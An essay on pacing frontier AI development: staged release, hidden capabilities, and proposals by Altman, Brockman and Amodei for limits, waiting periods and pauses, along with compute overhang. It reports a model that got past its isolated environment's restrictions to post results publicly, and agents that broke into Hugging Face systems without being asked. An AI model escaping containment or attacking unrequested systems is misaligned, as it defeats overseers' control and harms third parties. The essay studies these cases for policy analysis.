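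The developer may not need a million people either. In the same example, 300,000 conversations would reveal the ability 95% of the time. A staged release can give the developer much of the information that wide use would provide, with fewer people having access, though it will probably miss uses that only occur to people outside the first group.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a still smaller trial, in which the company gave some of its staff a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but this one kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions to post its results on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it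 had seen, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything and that developers should release models gradually. The case supports this, but it also weakens the argument for going straight to wide release, because monitored use by a limited group of employees was enough to expose the problem.

Developers can also use past conversations to test a model before release. AI Brief (2026) summarises an OpenAI method called Deployment Simulation, which used about 1.3 million anonymised conversations to predict how a new model would behave after launch. Its predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Models were also less likely to recognise that they were being tested. The method should work well for common behaviour but is less likely to find a new ability, because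 past users had no reason to ask for things that earlier models couldn't do.

Gradual release is hardest to apply to models with published parameters, but a developer can still offer such a model through its own servers first. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters the month after it released the model. During such a delay, the company and outside testers can watch how people use the model and try to draw out more of its ability, while the company can still decide to keep the parameters private.

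## Proposals to require safety work before further capability work

Testing a model before release and widening access gradually both happen after the model exists. Some people think this is too late for safety work. They argue that if tests can miss a dangerous ability, developers should have safeguards ready before the next advance rather than wait for a warning sign.

The argument has three steps:

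1. **The warning may be short.** Models can do more than tests show, so an unknown part of the safety buffer may already be gone.
2. **Safeguards may take longer to build than the warning lasts.** This could be true of protecting a model from theft, or of learning to monitor what it does.
3. **Safety work therefore has to come first.** Developers should begin it, or finish it, before they make models more capable.

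The first step fails if the hidden gap is small. With a two-doubling buffer, a doubling time of 3.6 months and continuous testing, a gap of half a doubling still leaves 5.4 months of warning. The second step fails for safeguards that developers can build quickly. OpenAI set and tested new security requirements for Astra in 25 days, so even a very short warning would leave enough time for such work. Alignment, the work of getting a model to pursue what people intend, is much slower. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

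The third step is the weakest. Few people object to starting safety work early, but finishing it before further capability work may be impossible. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers human alignment researchers too scarce and slow, and hopes that AI will do much of the work. If they are right, some safety work can't start until more capable models exist. Developers also can't build a specific safeguard against an ability that nobody has thought of. The case for finishing first is strongest for general safeguards such as security, isolation and monitoring, which don't depend on knowing the ability.

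In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general version of this idea, called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Only the relative speed matters, so a government could follow the principle by funding better monitoring methods without stopping anything. But the principle includes no rule for when the dangerous technology may advance or who decides, and it is hard to apply when the same research makes AI both safer and more capable. The proposals of 2026 are more specific.

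### Limits that rise as safeguards improve

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman consider building smarter AI imperative, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as compatible with doing so.

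Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports a proposal to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Pachocki had proposed. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. According to Kaplan, each company could adopt the common limits individually in Pachocki's version.

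A limit on the general strength of base models can stop a company before anyone knows which ability will be dangerous. Monitoring also helps, because someone watching a model's work may notice a skill that no test covered, but it can't reveal a skill that the model never uses. A limit on perplexity would still allow jumps like the one from GPT-4o to o3.

Companies would probably respond to such a limit by getting more out of their existing base models. That would weaken the limit, but it should also narrow the hidden gap, so tests would gradually become more accurate.

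Downes (2026), commenting on the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh if companies really have to prove their safeguards adequate, but fair if each company can judge its own proof. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in September, which Altman and Brockman say put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They want shared rules so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind.

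### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Both developments were already visible, so his argument doesn't depend on hidden ability. But if current models can do more than tests show, 6 to 12 months may be an overestimate.

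The first essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some kinds of cooperation are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

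In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes risk assessments, outside testing, the embedded evaluators, and two further principles that would directly slow capability work.

One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could extend it substantially. The other proposal would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

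The waiting period deals better with hidden ability. It ends on a date, so a misleadingly low score on a dangerous task can't shorten it, and testers get time to find out what the model can do before it speeds up research. Project Naptime's much better scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo appeared about two months after the first test, so a wait of 60 to 90 days might be long enough to find something similar. But the wait begins with a new model, so it gives no protection when someone finds a better way to use an old one. Someone also has to decide what counts as "significantly more capable", and that decision again depends partly on tests.

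The threshold rule depends much more on tests. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises rules that let a company proceed once it has made a convincing argument that its model is safe. Westover writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to say yes. If that is right, putting safeguards first doesn't remove the need for reliable tests, because the company now needs evidence about safety as well as capability.

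Westover also thinks such rules act too late, and compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it builds a model that the rule would block.

Anthropic has begun a weaker version of the plan on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest to improve security and alignment, and paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. The release pause clearly puts a safeguard first, because Anthropic has said which improvement it is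 waiting for.

The effects of the other two measures are probably small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how long each would delay two milestones, a fully automated AI researcher and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
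|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up as progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. All these figures are medians of wide ranges. Even the longest delay in the table is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work, so either the waiting period would need to be much longer or the other principles would have to produce most of the slowdown.

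### Stopping until researchers understand present models

Others want development to stop first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. The pause would provide time and show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors don't.

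These proposals differ in what has to happen before development resumes. Alfour imagines a company that gets everything out of its current models before building new ones. This would address capability overhang directly, though nobody could be sure that the company had found everything the models could do. Lifland and Westover want something harder to achieve, a reliable understanding of how to build dangerous AI safely.

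Someone would also have to approve the restart. Carlsmith calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting", and considers green-lighting harder to arrange between countries. International evaluators might need to see algorithms and other secrets that companies and governments don't want to share. Agreeing only to halt would be simpler, but if the halt couldn't last long, the question of when to resume would soon become urgent.

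*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a staged approach. The US government would start with a temporary pause, which is fairly easy to enforce, and then limit how companies use their computing power or which models they use for research. Eventually, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the law would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That would still add up to about 11% over a year. The assessors would also need to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and nobody has shown that they can.

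| Proposal | What comes first | What allows the next step | Who decides | Abilities nobody has seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Safeguards for each level, starting with monitoring | Showing that the safeguards are sufficient | Not specified | A general limit needs no list of dangers, but a perplexity limit misses gains after pretraining |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days without using the model to improve future ones | The end of the wait | A government agency could extend it | Testers get more time, but methods found later don't restart the clock |
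| Amodei's thresholds | Matching improvements in safety and security | Evidence from assessments and tests | Government, with licensed outside testers | Protection depends on the quality of the tests |
| Pause until present models are understood | Understanding of present models, or of how to build dangerous AI safely | High confidence in that understanding | Governments, preferably under an international agreement | No new models arrive, but existing ones may still have hidden abilities |

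A pause offers the best protection against abilities that only future models would have, but by itself it does nothing about abilities already hidden in the published parameters of existing models, which anyone can keep studying.

### How a pause could build up an overhang

The main argument against a pause is that it may only delay progress and make it more sudden when it resumes. During the pause, chip makers would continue to produce hardware, researchers to find better algorithms, and people to learn to get more out of existing models. When the pause ended, companies could use all of this at once. In this argument, "overhang" includes unused hardware and methods as well as unelicited ability.

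Altman made an early version of the argument in his February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that society would adapt better to a gradual transition than to a sudden one, so companies should release successively stronger systems and learn from each. He added that developing powerful AI sooner might slow the transition, because less unused computing power would have built up. Three months later, Altman and two colleagues called stopping superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*.

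Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, Leicht had earlier argued against a pause partly because there is little unused computing power today. If companies already use nearly all their chips, they can't suddenly speed up progress by using more of them. A pause might give up that advantage.

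Suppose there is no hidden gap at first, testing is continuous, and all developers pause for 12 months just as the best model reaches an alarm set two doublings below the danger threshold. Without the pause, capability would have doubled every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times during the year. Some share of that progress builds up during the pause, and in the worst case all of the built-up progress appears in the first new model on the day of the restart.

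| Share of normal progress that builds up | Stored doublings | Warning left after the restart | Total time from alarm to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | None | Not applicable | 7.2 months |
| 0% | 0 | 7.2 months | 19.2 months |
| 25% | 0.8 | 4.2 months | 16.2 months |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.2 months | 13.2 months |
| 100% | 3.3 | None | 12 months |

The overhang can leave no warning after the restart, but people building safeguards still get more time in total. Even if all the normal progress builds up during the pause, they have 12 months instead of 7.2. A three-month pause would leave the total at 7.2 months in that case.

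A pause helps more if there is already a hidden gap of 1.5 doublings, because it would extend the warning from 1.8 months to at least 12. But if the gap were more than two doublings, the existing model would already be past the threshold, and stopping new models wouldn't fix that.

The main drawback of a pause is that nobody sees the models that would have come in between. If 100% builds up, the first model after the pause is 3.3 doublings ahead of the last one tested. Without the pause, several models would probably have appeared in that range, and testers could have learned from each. This supports Altman's case for gradual deployment. A pause mainly helps with safeguards that developers can build without seeing the next models, and it makes evaluation harder just after the restart.

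The example also assumes that everyone stops. If one company paused and its rivals didn't, the rivals would still cross the threshold in 7.2 months.

### What determines how much builds up

The size of the overhang depends on which activities stop. Anthropic's research continues during its six-week delay to pretraining. Lifland estimates that the delay would gain two or three days out of 42, so about 94% of it would be lost. A pause that stops only large training runs may therefore gain very little time.

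Slowing the research itself should gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to research and development that makes AI more capable. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, by about a year. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

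A cap on research compute would slow algorithmic progress, but companies would keep their chips. They could move those chips from serving customers back to research as soon as the cap ended, so progress could restart abruptly unless the government raised the cap in stages.

A pause could also limit hardware. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* points to a US bill that would impose a moratorium on data centres and ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws to protect people from AI's dangers. This would reduce the amount of unused hardware in the US and make it harder for developers to move abroad. Carlsmith agrees that hardware is a good target for limits, because AI depends on large amounts of it from a very specific supply chain. Algorithms are harder to monitor, and as they improve, developers can do more with any hardware outside the agreement. Unless the limits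 tighten, the pause would become less stable over time.

Limiting how fast companies resume work after a pause can also help. In the example with 50% built up, spreading the stored progress over six months would leave 3.6 months of warning instead of 1.2. It would also let testers see intermediate models. But the government would have to hold companies back when each had the most to gain from moving first, so it would need to settle the schedule before the pause ended.

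Other critics fear that development might never resume. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* acknowledges a computing overhang as a possible drawback of a brief pause, but gives more weight to the risk of a ban becoming permanent. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would frighten investors away, so AI would advance only as chips slowly improved. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that society is unlikely to forget such a valuable technology, and considers stopping dangerous AI soon far more important than avoiding excessive regulation.

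The fear of an investment collapse conflicts with the strongest version of the overhang argument. If investors leave, companies won't keep buying chips at today's rate, so less hardware will pile up. More will pile up if investors expect a quick restart, but a permanent halt is then less likely. A critic can reasonably worry about both outcomes, but a single pause is unlikely to produce both in full.

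The value of a pause also depends on whether people use the time well. *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* doubts that researchers could do the necessary science during one. A commenter replied that the work seemed possible with enough political will and that existing models would still be available during a pause at the frontier. Amodei, who opposes a full pause, has described today's models as a gold mine of insight, which supports the reply. During a pause in 2023, researchers would have had much less to study.

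### Studying present models also makes them more capable

Whether or not development pauses, someone has to find out what existing models can do, and the same work can make those models more useful and more dangerous. For example, Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that reasoning training unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought, and that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that gave it confidence it could scale up this training. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 more than a year later.

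A safety team that had made the same discovery in 2023 could have given officials an early warning of a very large jump in mathematics and coding. If the team had published the method, other companies could also have built reasoning models sooner. Whether the benefit of such a warning outweighs the risk of speeding up capability work depends partly on whether developers already know the method and partly on how much the safety team reveals.

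The trade-off also depends on the subject. A small outside team is unlikely to add much to companies' existing work on coding. Tests for help with biological weapons are less likely to improve ordinary products, but they could produce instructions a criminal would want. The trade-off is hardest for general methods, such as a better scaffold or training technique, because these can improve both dangerous and commercial work.

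Rules that slow capability research can accidentally discourage such studies. Larsen and Dean would count towards the cap any computing that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. This is a sensible defence against companies relabelling capability work as safety work, but research into better elicitation would then compete with product research for the same limited computing power. A company could protect its product research by doing only shallow tests, which would leave more of the gap hidden.

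Lifland, Halstead and colleagues propose, as one option, that companies set aside perhaps 25% of their computing power for safety work and publish the code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Publication would make it harder to disguise capability research as safety research, but it would also give elicitation methods to everyone, including people with downloadable models that nobody can recall. The exceptions would therefore need to let companies share methods that bring out dangerous abilities only with auditors.

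Westover also points out that if a poor test result can block a model, companies have a reason to avoid tasks on which it might behave badly, such as hacking evaluations. A rule meant to put safety first could then leave everyone knowing less about what models can do. Regulators could counter this by setting a minimum standard for elicitation and having outside testers carry it out, so that a company couldn't proceed just by avoiding revealing tests.

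During a pause on new base models, researchers could close the gap between measured and latent capability in existing models while latent capability stayed the same. People setting thresholds would then have a better idea of how large a buffer they needed. But a restart plan would have to allow for a similar gain in the next models from the first day.
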